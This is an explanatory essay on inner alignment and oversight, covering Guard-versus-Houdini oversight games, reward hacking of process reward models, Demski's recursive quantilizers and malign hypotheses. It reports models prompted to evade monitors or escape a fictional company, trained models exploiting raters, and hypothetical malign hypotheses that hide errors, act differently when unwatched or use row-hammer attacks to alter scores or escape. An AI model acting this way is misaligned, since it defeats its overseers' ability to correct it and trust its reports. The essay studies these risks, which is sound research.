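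### Chains of overseers in four games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on such chains. They had language models play games in which a Guard tries to catch or stop a Houdini, a model with instructions to evade oversight. Each model received two Elo ratings, the kind that chess players have, one for playing Guard and one for playing Houdini. The Guard's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two players' ratings:

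P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give each side an even chance, and a Guard 400 points ahead wins 10 games in 11. The researchers measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and then fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with it.

To model a chain, they divided the gap in ability between a trusted Guard and the strongest Houdini into equal steps. The Guard first plays a slightly stronger Houdini. If the Guard wins, a model of that Houdini's strength becomes the next Guard, and this repeats up to the strongest Houdini. The chain succeeds only if the Guard wins at every step, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of winning each step. The last column of the table gives the chance of success across a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each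 game.

| Game | The Guard's task | Who gained from greater general ability | Success over 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | five villagers try to identify and vote out one hidden killer | both sides, the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Debate | judge which of two debaters is right | the judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | detect a hidden malfunction in a program | both sides, the Houdini more | 10.0% |
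| Wargames | keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company | the Guard | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In Backdoor Code, stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, but these were no harder to detect than weaker models' were, which makes the trend somewhat less alarming.

More steps don't always help, because each step becomes easier but all of them must succeed. Suppose that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. A single step across a 400-point gap in general ability then succeeds with probability 0.50. Two steps of 200 points succeed with probability 0.76 each, or 0.58 together, and three equal steps give 0.56. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, one step gives 0.09 and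 two give 0.06. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this second case, so adding steps doesn't help when a Guard and a Houdini of equal ability are evenly matched.

These percentages do not measure how often Hubinger's scheme would fail. The Houdinis were trying to evade oversight because they were prompted to, whereas his scheme is meant to catch a model before it starts trying. The Guards saw arguments, moves and programs, but could not inspect their opponents' internal workings. If access to a model's workings gives a rater a large advantage over an equally able learner, a chain could get much better results than these.

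The extrapolation is also long, because the 400-point gap is wider than the whole range of the 14 models tested, which scored from 1,103 to 1,377 points on Chatbot Arena. The researchers played only single games and calculated the results for chains from them. They say the steps in a real chain might depend on one another, which could make errors grow or shrink. The models date from early 2025 or before, and far more capable ones now exist. The dependence on the Guard's advantage at equal ability probably carries over to newer models, and designers could try to measure that advantage before trusting a chain.

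### Training against a learned rater

Process reward models are trained to rate each step of a solution, so that people don't have to read every step themselves. They work well for choosing the best of several finished solutions. Using one as the reward in training is riskier, because training then favors whatever the rater scores highly, and the model being trained can get high scores by exploiting the rater's flaws, which researchers call reward hacking.

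The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, tried process reward models early in the project and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several AI projects developed, lists their reasons. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also wrote that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs repeated retraining.

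The first stages of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training used fixed rules that check the final answer and the format. Learned reward models for helpfulness and safety were added only in the last stage, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a regularly updated survey. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model then exploited the helpfulness reward model and performed worse on complex reasoning tasks. That reward model judged whole answers, so the weakness isn't limited to reward models that rate individual steps.

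"Inevitably" is a strong word for one team's experience. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the trouble came from the rater and how much from the way training used its scores. They trained a process reward model on a public set of human step ratings. The model was good by the standards of the time, with the best average score on a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution. They then used it to train small language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems.

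Training usually values a step by adding its rating to the ratings of all later steps. Suppose a solution has two planning steps rated 2 each, followed by a wrong calculation rated −1. The sums from each step onward are 3, 1 and −1. Training therefore makes the planning more likely and the calculation less likely, although the answer is wrong. The models in the experiment learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at its 25th step, and by the 80th the average score on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30.

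Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so that the worst step sets the value of everything leading up to it. In the example, all three steps then get −1. This worked much better than the sum. The best saved version averaged 49.3, compared with 48.3 for a model whose training checked only final answers, and reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. But around step 270 the rater's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun writing replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The rater reads from left to right, so its high ratings for these openings could not take into account that no solution followed.

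Every run that relied on the process reward model alone eventually failed this way. Adding known answers for about a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the best average to 53.3, though the same addition didn't stabilize the version that used sums.

In another run that gave the process ratings double weight, the model learned to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five updates after these solutions appeared. The rater might have caught the repetition if its training data had included examples of it. The checker was a fixed program, so even a grader that isn't trained can have exploitable flaws.

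### Rating error or inner misalignment

None of this was an inner alignment failure in the language models that received the ratings. Hubinger and colleagues count a learned reward model as one way designers specify the base objective. The language models became good at collecting the reward the designers had set up, but that reward was wrong.

The first collapse gives no sign that the rater itself was misaligned. The rater was trained to agree with people's ratings of steps, so an inner alignment failure would mean that it had come to pursue something else. In the example that the researchers analyse, it correctly gave the wrong steps negative scores. The damage came from adding the scores up, a rule that the designers chose.

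The rater mistakenly gave high marks to replies that offered a "Happy Birthday" greeting in place of a proof. In the terms that Langosco and colleagues used, it seems to have lacked skill rather than had the wrong goal, since it had no way to see that the reply was about to end. In an inner alignment failure, the rater would still recognize bad steps but would pass some of them in a pattern that served an aim of its own, for instance by favouring learners that share a particular goal. Cheng and colleagues report nothing of the kind, though their experiments weren't designed to find it.

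These results therefore don't support Demski's claim that second-level hypotheses are malign as often as first-level ones, but they do count against Hubinger's hope that overfitting to the rater is manageable. A fairly good rater with no apparent aims of its own lasted about 270 steps before a small model learned to exploit it. Hubinger's rater would be harder to exploit, since it includes a person and improves along with the learner, whereas this one stayed fixed. Cheng and colleagues recommend retraining the rater as the learner changes, which DeepSeek's developers complained was expensive.

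More examples of bad replies should improve an honest but fallible rater, but they would do much less about a malign rater that already agrees with people on every example they can label. Known answers help against both, because they don't depend on the rater's judgment. They are available for school mathematics, but much less so for long-range forecasts or one-off decisions, where the case for process-based feedback is strongest.

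## A learner that accepts feedback on itself

Nobody rates the reasoning of the top rater, however many raters the designers stack up. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski proposes replacing the stack with a single learner that accepts feedback on everything it does, including how it handles feedback.

He had run into a similar regress in choosing an objective. Designers who can't write down the right values can have a system learn them, but then they have to specify how it learns. If the system learns that too, they have to specify how it learns to learn. Each step corrects some mistakes and leaves a new specification that could be wrong. People can give feedback on only the first few of these levels, so a separate learner at each level above those would get none.

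A single learner could apply lessons from one level to the others. For example, preferring simple explanations is a sensible starting rule both for predicting the weather and for judging one's own methods, and reasoning that manipulates people is bad at every level. One reader of *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* commented that people's thoughts about things are mixed together with their thoughts about thoughts. Demski replied that this doesn't matter, because the learner only has to be able to accept each kind of feedback and doesn't have to sort its thoughts into levels.

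### Why striking out hypotheses isn't enough

A person can already give a Bayesian learner feedback on a hypothesis by setting its probability to zero. In the CoinRun example, doing this made similar hypotheses more probable. *Learning Normativity* shows that the same happens in Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs, with more weight on shorter ones.

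One might have expected feedback to generalize here, because programs that share an opening stretch of code, or prefix, form families that can have much in common. A prefix can even define a new programming language for the rest of the program. If one member of a family is malign, the others deserve suspicion.

Suppose programs a1, a2 and a3 share a prefix and program b1 has a different one. The first column of the table gives their probabilities. A person finds that a1 is malign and removes it. The learner divides the other three probabilities by 0.7 so that they add up to 1, which gives the second column. The combined probability of the programs with the shared prefix has dropped from 0.6 to 0.43, but only because a1 is gone. Programs a2 and a3 have each become more probable, although both should now look worse.

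| Program | Before | After striking out a1 | With a variable for each family |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | 0.200 | 0.286 | 0.142 |
| a3 | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| b1 | 0.400 | 0.571 | 0.787 |

The designers could fix this by adding a variable for whether a family is bad. Suppose a family is bad with probability 0.5, and each member is malign with probability 0.9 in a bad family and 0.1 in a good one. Before any feedback, a2 is malign with probability 0.5. After a person judges a1 malign, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the family is bad to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. The probability that a2 is malign is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

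If the learner also multiplies each program's weight by its chance of being benign, the factor is 0.18 for a2 and a3, and 0.5 for b1, whose family nobody has examined. The third column shows the resulting weights. The two relatives of a1, a2 and a3, have lost weight, as they should.

But the learner now has a new top level, the assumptions behind the variable. Feedback passes through the variable to the programs but doesn't reach those assumptions. If people found twenty malign programs in the family, the estimate for the next one would still not go above 0.9, because the designers chose that number. If b1 has the same fault as a1 under a different prefix, b1 still benefits from a1's removal, because the designers also chose to group programs by prefix. The designers could have the learner estimate the 0.9 from data, but it would need a starting assumption about that number, which feedback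 wouldn't reach.

The top level in this example is only a few numbers, so it can't have aims, though it can be wrong. But a judge that could recognize malign code in unfamiliar forms would probably be a large learned model, and would then have the same weakness as the second-level rater.

Neural networks don't have the Bayesian learner's difficulty in quite the same form. A penalty on one computation changes weights that the network also uses elsewhere, so its effects spread automatically. Demski accepts in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that trainers can apply such penalties, but he says they lack a theory as rigorous as those for other kinds of learning. Without one, nobody can predict where a penalty's effects will spread, or guarantee that they will reach the malign hypotheses and leave the good ones alone.

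The person who reviewed Demski's follow-up, *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), for the *Alignment Newsletter* doubted that learning needs to be built in at every level. The reviewer argued in the comments that a learner can become more sophisticated than the scheme that trained it, so training with a crude rule for interpreting people's choices might still produce a model that interprets instructions sensibly at every level. But the reviewer conceded that one would still have to ask whether the network had learned the intended concept, which is the inner alignment problem again.

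### Hypotheses that rate one another

Without a separate judge, the learner has to use its hypotheses to evaluate hypotheses. Demski wrote in a comment under *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that each hypothesis would then need to include both claims about the world and a way of evaluating hypotheses, itself included. How much the learner trusts a hypothesis would therefore depend partly on how much it already trusts that hypothesis.

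An example with two hypotheses, H and K, shows how awkward this is. Each divides one unit of approval between itself and the other. H gives 0.9 to itself and 0.1 to K, while K gives 0.2 to H and 0.8 to itself. Let x be the learner's trust in H and 1 − x its trust in K. Suppose x must equal the total approval H receives, with each hypothesis's approval weighted by the learner's trust in that hypothesis. Then x = 0.9x + 0.2(1 − x), so x is two thirds.

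The rule is easy to abuse, even though that result looks reasonable. If H gives itself the whole unit and K doesn't change, the only solution is x = 1, so H gets all the trust because it never approves of a rival. If both hypotheses approve only of themselves, every value of x is a solution, so the rule doesn't determine x.

Evidence causes more trouble, because reapplying the approvals can erase its effect. In the first pair, the learner places two thirds of its trust on H. If it observes something twice as probable under K as under H, Bayes' rule moves the trust to one half each. If the learner then keeps applying the approvals, trust in H rises to 0.55, then to 0.585, and eventually returns to two thirds.

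Demski was referring to this kind of interaction when he wrote that the scheme seems to violate Bayes' rule. An observation first changes the learner's trust in each hypothesis directly. It then changes that trust again, because some hypotheses approve or disapprove of others and have themselves gained or lost trust. A better rule might avoid these results, but Demski didn't have one, and he wrote that how it should all work "seems quite unclear".

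A commenter thought the problem was easier than this and guessed that a couple of people could solve it part-time in a few years. The commenter imagined a system that keeps a log of its thoughts, with one component that reads the log, judges the thoughts and modifies the system. The component also judges itself, so it sometimes modifies itself. The commenter foresaw that this might need too much computing power, or that the component might disable itself or edit away its ability to make further good edits, but thought both problems were manageable.

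Demski agreed that the obstacle might not take years to overcome. He had stressed it mainly because he expected readers to suggest adding another level, which doesn't solve it. He thought it was harder to meet this demand together with his others, such as coping with mistaken feedback, because even if each demand has an easy solution, those solutions might not work together.

The log does let feedback reach the component that applies it, but that component judges its own thoughts by the same standards it is supposed to be judging. A component with one bad standard could check a complete log of its own reasoning and find nothing wrong, much as H finds nothing wrong with H.

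A reader of *Learning Normativity* suggested another way to get rid of the levels. The system would assume that somebody is trying to tell it something, and infer what that person must have meant by choosing this message over others. In the word game Codenames, a player who hears the clue "blue" can rule out the pair "sky" and "water", because a partner who meant those would have said "weather". The system could also treat its own source code as a message, and recognize a bug in it as something its designers didn't mean.

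Demski objected that this fixes one model of communication in advance, and the system might never get beyond it. The reader largely agreed, and added that essentially no theory showed that a system could. Treating the source code as a message might let the system revise even that model, but Demski thought this would be very difficult.

### Recursive quantilizers

Demski offered one worked design to show that his demands weren't impossible. It builds on the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to systems that maximize a score. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of a maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

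A quantilizer ranks options from a "safe distribution" by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, rather than picking the one with the highest score. A safe distribution is a source of options that are rarely catastrophic, such as the things people ordinarily do.

Suppose that 100 of a million possible plans are catastrophic, so the chance of catastrophe from a random plan is c = 0.0001. A maximizer with a flawed scoring rule might pick one of the 100 every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the 10,000 plans with the highest scores. Even if all 100 catastrophic plans are among them, the chance of picking one is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. In general, the risk is at most c/q.

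This bound holds however wrong the scoring rule is, which is why Demski liked quantilizers as a starting point. But optimizing harder, by lowering q, weakens the safety guarantee. In the example, the bound rises to 10% at q = 0.001 and to 100% at q = 0.0001, where it rules nothing out.

Somebody still has to supply the scoring rule, the safe distribution and q, and could get any of them wrong, so *Learning Normativity* has quantilizers choose these as well. Each option is a package containing an answer for the user, a scoring rule, a safe distribution and a value of q, so that one process can choose all four. Demski calls this package a UTAA, for "unified type for all arguments". The quantilizer takes three packages and produces a new one, using the scoring rule from the first, the safe distribution from the second and the q from the third. Each of those three was produced from three earlier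 packages, and so on back through a branching tree.

After enough generations, the mix of packages may stop changing. If the learner draws three packages from the mix, quantilizes, and on average gets the same mix back, the mix is a stationary distribution. Further levels of learning to learn would then add nothing, so the learner can take a package from the mix and give the user that package's answer.

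A much simpler process shows how such distributions behave. Suppose every package is either benign or malign, and each new package is produced by three from the previous generation. The new package is benign if at least two of those three are. If a share g of one generation is benign, the share in the next is 3g² − 2g³. Starting from 60%, the benign share rises to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and 97%, and approaches 100%. Starting from 40%, it falls by the same amounts and approaches zero. The stationary distributions are at 0%, 50% and 100%, and the process moves away from 50% after any disturbance.

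A stationary distribution isn't necessarily good, and Demski expects "lots of crazy fixed points". People have to steer the process toward one they want through the starting distribution, which determines where the process ends up. The learner assigns a probability to each possible starting distribution, and feedback changes those probabilities.

For example, suppose the learner gives two possible starting distributions, S and T, a probability of 0.5 each. Package X makes up 20% of the final mix if the process starts from S, and 1% if it starts from T. When a person rates X as bad, the learner could multiply each probability by the chance that a package drawn from the final mix isn't X, which is 0.8 for S and 0.99 for T. After rescaling, the probability of S is 0.447, and after ten such ratings it is 0.11.

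This generalizes in a way that striking out hypotheses does not, because it lowers the probability of both X and whatever else S tends to produce, including the packages whose scoring rules favoured X.

The same method lets a person rate an answer, a scoring rule, a safe distribution, or how one package's scoring rule scores another package. Scoring rules can also read the code of other packages, so people could teach them to give suspicious code a very low score. Demski admits that the method needs huge computing power, because the only known way to find out what a starting distribution leads to is to run a large tree many times.

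### Malign ancestors that disappear

Demski at first thought that this design brought the levels down to one. By the end of *Learning Normativity*, he had found a flaw at the top of the tree. If most packages in the starting distribution are malign, they could select successors that look benign but contain subtle, deadly bugs. After a few generations, the malign packages would be gone, but their bugs would be widespread.

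Feedback then arrives too late. If a malign package M makes up most of the first generation but none of the final mix, a package drawn from the final mix is certain not to be M. A bad rating of M therefore multiplies the probability of that starting distribution by 1, leaving it unchanged. Raters could still mark down M's successors, but they would have to spot a subtle bug, whereas M's own code might have been openly malign.

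People could rate the starting distribution directly and remove M from it. But nothing in the design selected M, so the rating could count only against M itself, and people would be back to removing malign hypotheses one at a time.

Demski repairs this by considering only starting distributions that are already stationary. The mix in these distributions is the same in every generation, so an ancestor can't vanish. If M is there at the start, it is also there at the end, where a bad rating counts against it and against whatever tends to select it.

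He calls this repair "annoyingly non-constructive" because it specifies which distributions are allowed but gives no way of finding them. In the simple process with benign and malign packages, a little algebra gives all three distributions. For a mix of programs, the obvious method is to run generation after generation until the mix settles, which means running the malign packages.

Demski considered another fault even more serious. Once the learner has changed its probabilities in response to a rating, that change is permanent. If the learner works out that a rater is careless just before lunch, it can't go back and discount the ratings from that hour. The system may learn a great deal about interpreting feedback, but this doesn't alter how it responds to feedback, so the learning to learn is rather shallow.

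### The second design

*Recursive Quantilizers II* appeared in December 2020 and tries to correct both faults. The package becomes a question-answering system, which the learner can ask for a scoring rule, for a safe distribution or for the answer to a user's question. Training goes as follows:

1. People supply a safe distribution of question-answering systems and a simple scoring rule that turns their explicit ratings into points.
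2. The learner quantilizes, which gives a new distribution of systems.
3. It trains a model to imitate that distribution cheaply.
4. It draws two systems from the model, asks one for a scoring rule and the other for a safe distribution, and quantilizes again.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until another round makes no difference.

The ratings cover process as well as answers. People label whole systems as "ok" or "bad" after examining their code, label steps in a system's execution, and build toy examples of bad reasoning. They can also mark down systems that are too lenient toward bad systems. Each system gets its rating from another system produced by an independent series of rounds, so no system rates itself.

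The first round takes every rating literally, and later rounds may reinterpret them. If people notice that some systems promote themselves and ignore any criticism of this habit, they can add a bad rating, and the first round removes those systems before they can reinterpret it. Later systems can still conclude that some other rating was a mistake. Demski wanted both properties, which are hard to combine because a learner that is allowed to reinterpret any rating could use that freedom to ignore it.

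Unlike the two-level design in the last section, this design ends the regress in a scoring rule that people wrote and can read, which is an improvement. But the rule can only select among the systems in the safe distribution, and most of Demski's new doubts concern that distribution.

One problem is that the risk bound can become useless by the second round. With c = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, the first round has a risk of at most 1%. If the next round draws on options that are as risky as the first round's results, its bound is 0.01 divided by 0.01, or 100%. Demski thought this might be avoidable if each round also made the system better at recognizing catastrophes. A comment under the post suggests requiring every new system to halve the risk. The risks of successive rounds would then be at most 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which never add up to more than 2%. But earlier systems would have to estimate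 those risks, and one bad estimate could lead to a catastrophe.

Errors also spread from round to round. If either the scoring rule or the safe distribution is poor enough, the result is poor. Suppose 99% of systems are good and a new system is good only if both systems behind it are. After one round 98% are good, and after seven rounds only 28% are. In the simple process with three packages, two good ones could outvote a bad one, but the quantilizer itself doesn't guarantee such a correction, so the scoring rules have to be good enough to catch the errors.

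Demski also expects many other value systems to be as coherent as the one people want, and as able to perpetuate themselves. Suppose one system in a million has the values people want and one in a thousand has some other coherent set. The learner needs q to be about one in a million to find the first kind, while c is at least one in a thousand. The bound c/q is then at least about 1,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

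The same comment suggests drawing new systems from close to one that people already trust, so that the quantilizer only has to improve a good system, not find one. This requires a measure of closeness, which is hard to define. For example, a system might differ from the trusted one in a single answer, keeping today's values but preferring that its successor have the opposite ones.

By the end of the post, Demski suspected that quantilizers were the wrong place to start. He also disliked that each round rebuilds its idea of good reasoning using only the previous round, and that a quantilizer produces a single result when a collection of partial models might work better.

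*Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024) returned to the design in a review of four ways to learn values when no fixed set of values is the correct one. Its author hoped to follow the review with a small experiment on how well such methods work in practice. Demski himself moved on to other ideas in his sequence *Pointing at Normativity*, which continues with posts on meaning and agency and with the 2024 argument for complete feedback. That argument uses a market of traders instead of quantilizers.

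### Where the learner has to start

A learner that generalizes from feedback also has to interpret it. Suppose a rater tells the CoinRun learner that tracking a place is bad. A benign learner might conclude that it should look for the object that brought the reward, while a malign one might conclude that it should track places in a way the rater can't detect. The rating is correct and consistent with both conclusions, so which one the learner draws depends on its existing standards.

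This is why Demski wants the learner to start out benign. The hope in *Learning Normativity* is that benign states form a basin of attraction, a region from which the learner's own corrections move it toward better states. In the simple process with three packages, the basin is everything above 50% benign. Nobody knows how large the basin would be for a real learner, or how to tell from inside the process whether the learner is in it.

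*Recursive Quantilizers II* describes how the outcome might depend on the amount of human feedback. With very little, repeated rounds of self-improvement probably produce nonsense. With a moderate amount, the learner may get on the right track but has a high risk of becoming capable and malign. With enough, it ends up aligned no matter how many rounds it goes through. People can't provide all the feedback in advance, so Demski recommends few rounds while the learner has had little feedback. He imagines that at the very start of training, people would often restart from scratch with all the new feedback included.

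The *Alignment Newsletter* reviewer thought any such learner faces a dilemma. If the order of the feedback matters, a few bad early ratings can make the learner misinterpret all the later ones. If the order doesn't matter, the learner can't get better at interpreting feedback as it goes. Demski answered that, in principle, restarting after each new piece of feedback would avoid both problems. Each restart puts all the feedback so far into the first, literal round, so no rating gains an advantage by coming first, and the later rounds still improve the interpretation.

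He admitted that constant restarts would be impractical and said he proposed them only to show that the two aims are compatible. The reviewer wasn't persuaded, and they dropped the matter without finding out where they differed. Restarting seems to answer the point about order. It doesn't help if the ratings are mostly wrong, or if applying them literally in the first round removes the systems that would have interpreted them best.

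In their 2021 review of *Learning Normativity*, Jérémy, Shimi and Collman raised a more general form of the problem of where the learner starts. They accepted that a level which takes feedback on itself would stop the regress, but wrote that it would be "highly dependent on its initial prior", the assumptions it begins with. They saw no guarantee that all self-examining processes would reach the same conclusions about feedback and norms. They also asked what would give feedback on a rule that the learner applies at every level, such as a preference for simple explanations. They didn't consider this a refutation, because Demski had offered a list of open problems rather than a finished method.

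They question where such processes end up, because a process can settle in the wrong place. The simple process settles whether it starts from 60% or from 40%, but with opposite results. Two learners could also settle on different but acceptable ideas of good reasoning, just as two good teachers can, so disagreement matters only if some of the possible endpoints are malign.

Commenters on other posts have reached similar conclusions. One reader of *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* was optimistic because a learner that revises itself until it approves of its own workings can end up in only a few states, so small differences at the start should make no difference at the end. That is true well inside a basin (the set of starting points that lead to the same end state), but not at its edge, where a learner that starts at 51% benign goes to 100% and one that starts at 49% goes to zero.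 A commenter on *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* thought that a sufficiently clever AI system would probably reach some state that it no longer wants to change, but that this would be hard to prove for any real system because the system can also modify itself.

The need for a benign start makes the argument nearly circular, because whole-process feedback is supposed to produce inner alignment but works only on a learner that already interprets correction in good faith. This requirement is weaker than full alignment, since the learner may begin with crude ideas as long as it improves them when people object, but it may still be too strong. In the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski found it plausible that a scheme like his needs so much competence at the outset that reaching it would already require a method for aligning superhuman systems, which would make the scheme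 unnecessary. He thought the scheme would be more useful if people can align a series of gradually more capable systems with gradually better tools, because one of those systems could eventually serve as the starting point.

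## What remains if every rating is correct

Suppose the learner starts out benign and interprets ratings in good faith, and every rating correctly judges the reasoning it covers. The learner could still reason badly in situations that nobody rated, or make errors so rare that they barely affect its ratings. Training could miss the best hypothesis because the search stops too soon or a hypothesis manipulates the search. A hypothesis could also do harm while the learner is running it, before anyone has rated it.

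### Situations that nobody rated

However many ratings people give, inductive bias still affects how the learner reasons about everything they haven't rated. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, concludes that this bias matters more to a model's behaviour in new conditions than the training score does.

A commenter on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* imagined a shepherd who trains a young lion as a sheepdog by punishing it whenever it tries to eat a sheep. The grown lion may want to protect sheep, or it may only want to avoid punishment, in which case it might eat the shepherd while he sleeps. Demski replied that the lion needs feedback other than rewards. If the shepherd could make it imagine scenarios where nobody is watching, he could rate its choices there too. But a system might deliberately behave differently in imagined scenarios than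 in real ones, so Demski also wanted feedback on which kinds of thinking are acceptable.

What process-based feedback can catch depends on what the rater examines. Suppose a program contains an instruction to ignore its users after a certain date. A rater who reads the whole program can mark it down for that instruction years before the date, but one who follows only the computations it runs in training will never see the instruction take effect.

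Correct ratings of whole hypotheses would therefore close much of the gap, but the rater would have to know what each hypothesis would do in situations that haven't arisen. Another commenter hoped to identify dangerous hypotheses by testing whether they pursue goals. Demski answered that any such test must assume an environment. The real environment will differ from it, and a malign hypothesis could exploit the difference to look benign.

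Designers could also try to make training prefer hypotheses that are unlikely to be malign, such as short programs. Demski doubts that a malign program would be longer than a benign one. A malign program needs goals and a way of planning as well as a model of the world, but if the world contains people, any good model of it already describes goals and planning. Inserting a short piece of code may also be enough to turn any benign program into a malign one.

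Fast programs are another candidate. The speed prior, a variant of Solomonoff induction, treats each doubling of a program's running time like one extra bit of length. Suppose a program needs a 20-bit answer. Storing the answer adds 20 bits to the program's length. Searching for it among about a million possibilities (2²⁰) adds a running-time penalty of about 20 bits, plus the length of the search code. The penalty therefore rules out only searches slower than this one, and a clever algorithm is often much faster.

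A harsher speed penalty might not help either. People need roughly the same amount of processing for each response, so a fixed limit on computation per response doesn't exclude humanlike intelligence. A malign program that has to finish a long calculation before it can do harm could also spread the work over the whole time it is in use. Demski concluded in 2021 that there was no strong basis yet for thinking that speed penalties help.

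### Errors that are rare but not random

Suppose a learner makes ten million decisions and gets one in 100,000 wrong, for a total of 100 errors. Suppose too that an error would be catastrophic in 10,000 of those decisions, or one in 1,000. If the errors fall at random, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 10%. If a malign hypothesis determines when the errors occur, all 100 can fall among the 10,000 decisions where they would be catastrophic, even though the error rate is the same.

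Demski is concerned with errors "selected adversarially rather than distributed randomly". He argues that such errors can make a learner unsafe to plan with even if it is nearly ideal for making predictions. Bounding its average error isn't enough unless the bound gives more weight to the decisions that matter most.

Even perfect raters could easily miss such errors if they rated only decisions. If they examined a random 1% of the ten million, they would find one error on average and have a 37% chance of finding none. If the hypothesis made no errors until after training, they would find none however many decisions they examined. Process-based feedback does better here, because a hypothesis that errs only under certain conditions has to keep checking whether those conditions hold. A rater who could see that check could give the hypothesis a lower rating even if every decision so far had been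 right.

In February 2021, Michael Cohen published a proposal for systems that learn to imitate a person. The system keeps, say, its 100 most probable hypotheses and acts only when they agree. Otherwise it asks the person what to do and discards the hypotheses that predicted the answer wrongly. If at least one of the 100 is benign and always as accurate as the rest, malign hypotheses can't control what the system does, because it asks the person whenever their predictions differ from the benign one's.

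Demski doubted that the top 100 hypotheses would always include a benign one. One could produce the 100 hypotheses by training a network 100 times. If each run had an independent 10% chance of producing a benign hypothesis, 22 runs would give a 90% chance of at least one. But runs of the same procedure would probably all fail for the same reasons. A benign hypothesis could also be dropped through bad luck. In Demski's example, a system is learning to imitate Sally, and a benign hypothesis happens to be right about her opinions on flowers while a malign one happens to be right about her opinions on butter. If butter becomes important to Sally, the benign hypothesis may drop out of the top 100. Cohen answered that such luck should affect benign and malign hypotheses alike.

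Demski and Cohen disagreed most about the system's requests for help. Demski thought the decisive flaw was that a malign hypothesis can choose when the system asks. It might make a self-driving car ask in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre, or use the timing to influence the outside world. Cohen replied that a hypothesis can force a question only by making a wrong prediction, which removes it from the list. It therefore gets one chance, and choosing one moment out of a million conveys only about 20 bits of information. Cohen didn't believe this was enough to cause a catastrophe, but Demski assumed that a sufficiently intelligent malign hypothesis could exploit any channel it controlled. Correct ratings of the hypotheses' reasoning would help Cohen's system, because people could remove a malign hypothesis before it made a wrong prediction.

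### A search that misses the best hypothesis

Correct ratings give the best hypotheses the highest scores, but training may still fail to find them. A neural network learns through many small changes that mostly improve its score. Suppose a hypothesis with a slightly wrong goal scores 90 and one with the right goal scores 99, but every gradual route between them passes through hypotheses that score 80. Training may then stay at the slightly wrong goal, even though every score is correct.

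Something similar can happen when scores are equal. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Byrnes expects the future systems he has in mind to learn on a "finders keepers" basis. If several value functions (the system's estimates of how good things are) predict past rewards equally well, the system tends to keep the first one it finds.

Much theoretical work on neural networks tries to show that training rarely gets stuck at a bad score. One commenter on Demski's post found this research frightening, because it sets no limit on how many solutions score well, and the more there are, the more likely it is that some are deceptive. AISI asks whether learning theory can detect that a model has settled at a local optimum. This matters for oversight methods whose guarantees hold only if training gets close enough to its intended end point.

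A hypothesis could also influence the search. For example, a network might make a useful skill depend on its wrong goal, so that any small change to the goal would spoil the skill and lower the score. Perfect raters would give both the wrong goal and the dependence bad ratings, but training would still have to get past the temporary loss of the skill. Whether it did would depend on how far the score dropped and on the search method.

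### Harm before the rating arrives

Demski's list of dangers includes hypotheses that attack the computer they run on. In a row-hammer attack, a program accesses parts of a memory chip so often that it changes data stored nearby. A hypothesis could use this to raise its own recorded score, or use a security hole to communicate with the outside world. In the first case, the raters would have judged correctly, but training would use the altered score.

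The researcher Vanessa Kosoy calls malign hypotheses of this kind "non-Cartesian daemons". Cartesian daemons, by contrast, use only the system's intended inputs and outputs and cause harm through their answers.

*Learning Normativity* warns that giving a malign hypothesis a low probability doesn't help if the learner still runs it. Neural network training is less exposed in one respect, because it runs only the current network. But if training reaches a malign network, that network may run many times before anyone notices.

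People could avoid the danger by rating every hypothesis before running it, but this is impractical for a million programs. They could also isolate the computer, but Byrnes thinks it is probably very hard to contain a system that is trying to get out. Kosoy mentions homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting them, as a possible protection, but warns that it might take too much computing power. Better ratings would do little to solve these computer security problems.

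### Good ratings as a goal

A learner might also come to pursue well-rated reasoning for its own sake. A medical student who earns marks for following the correct routine might come to care about the routine rather than the patient's recovery. If the ratings are correct, the two aims lead to the same reasoning wherever people rate it, much as the two goals did in CoinRun. The aims lead to different reasoning when no rating will follow or when the learner can influence its ratings.

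Raters who see only the written steps can't tell the two aims apart, because both produce the same steps. With whole-process feedback, raters could mark down the wrong aim even when it leads to good work. The objection is therefore much stronger against step ratings than against Demski's proposal.

Byrnes's 2023 post examines a version of process-based supervision that he discussed with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. The system does its hidden thinking in isolation, and people audit a small fraction of its proposed steps before anyone carries them out. Each rating applies only to the work the system has done since its previous step. The method is now also called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval").

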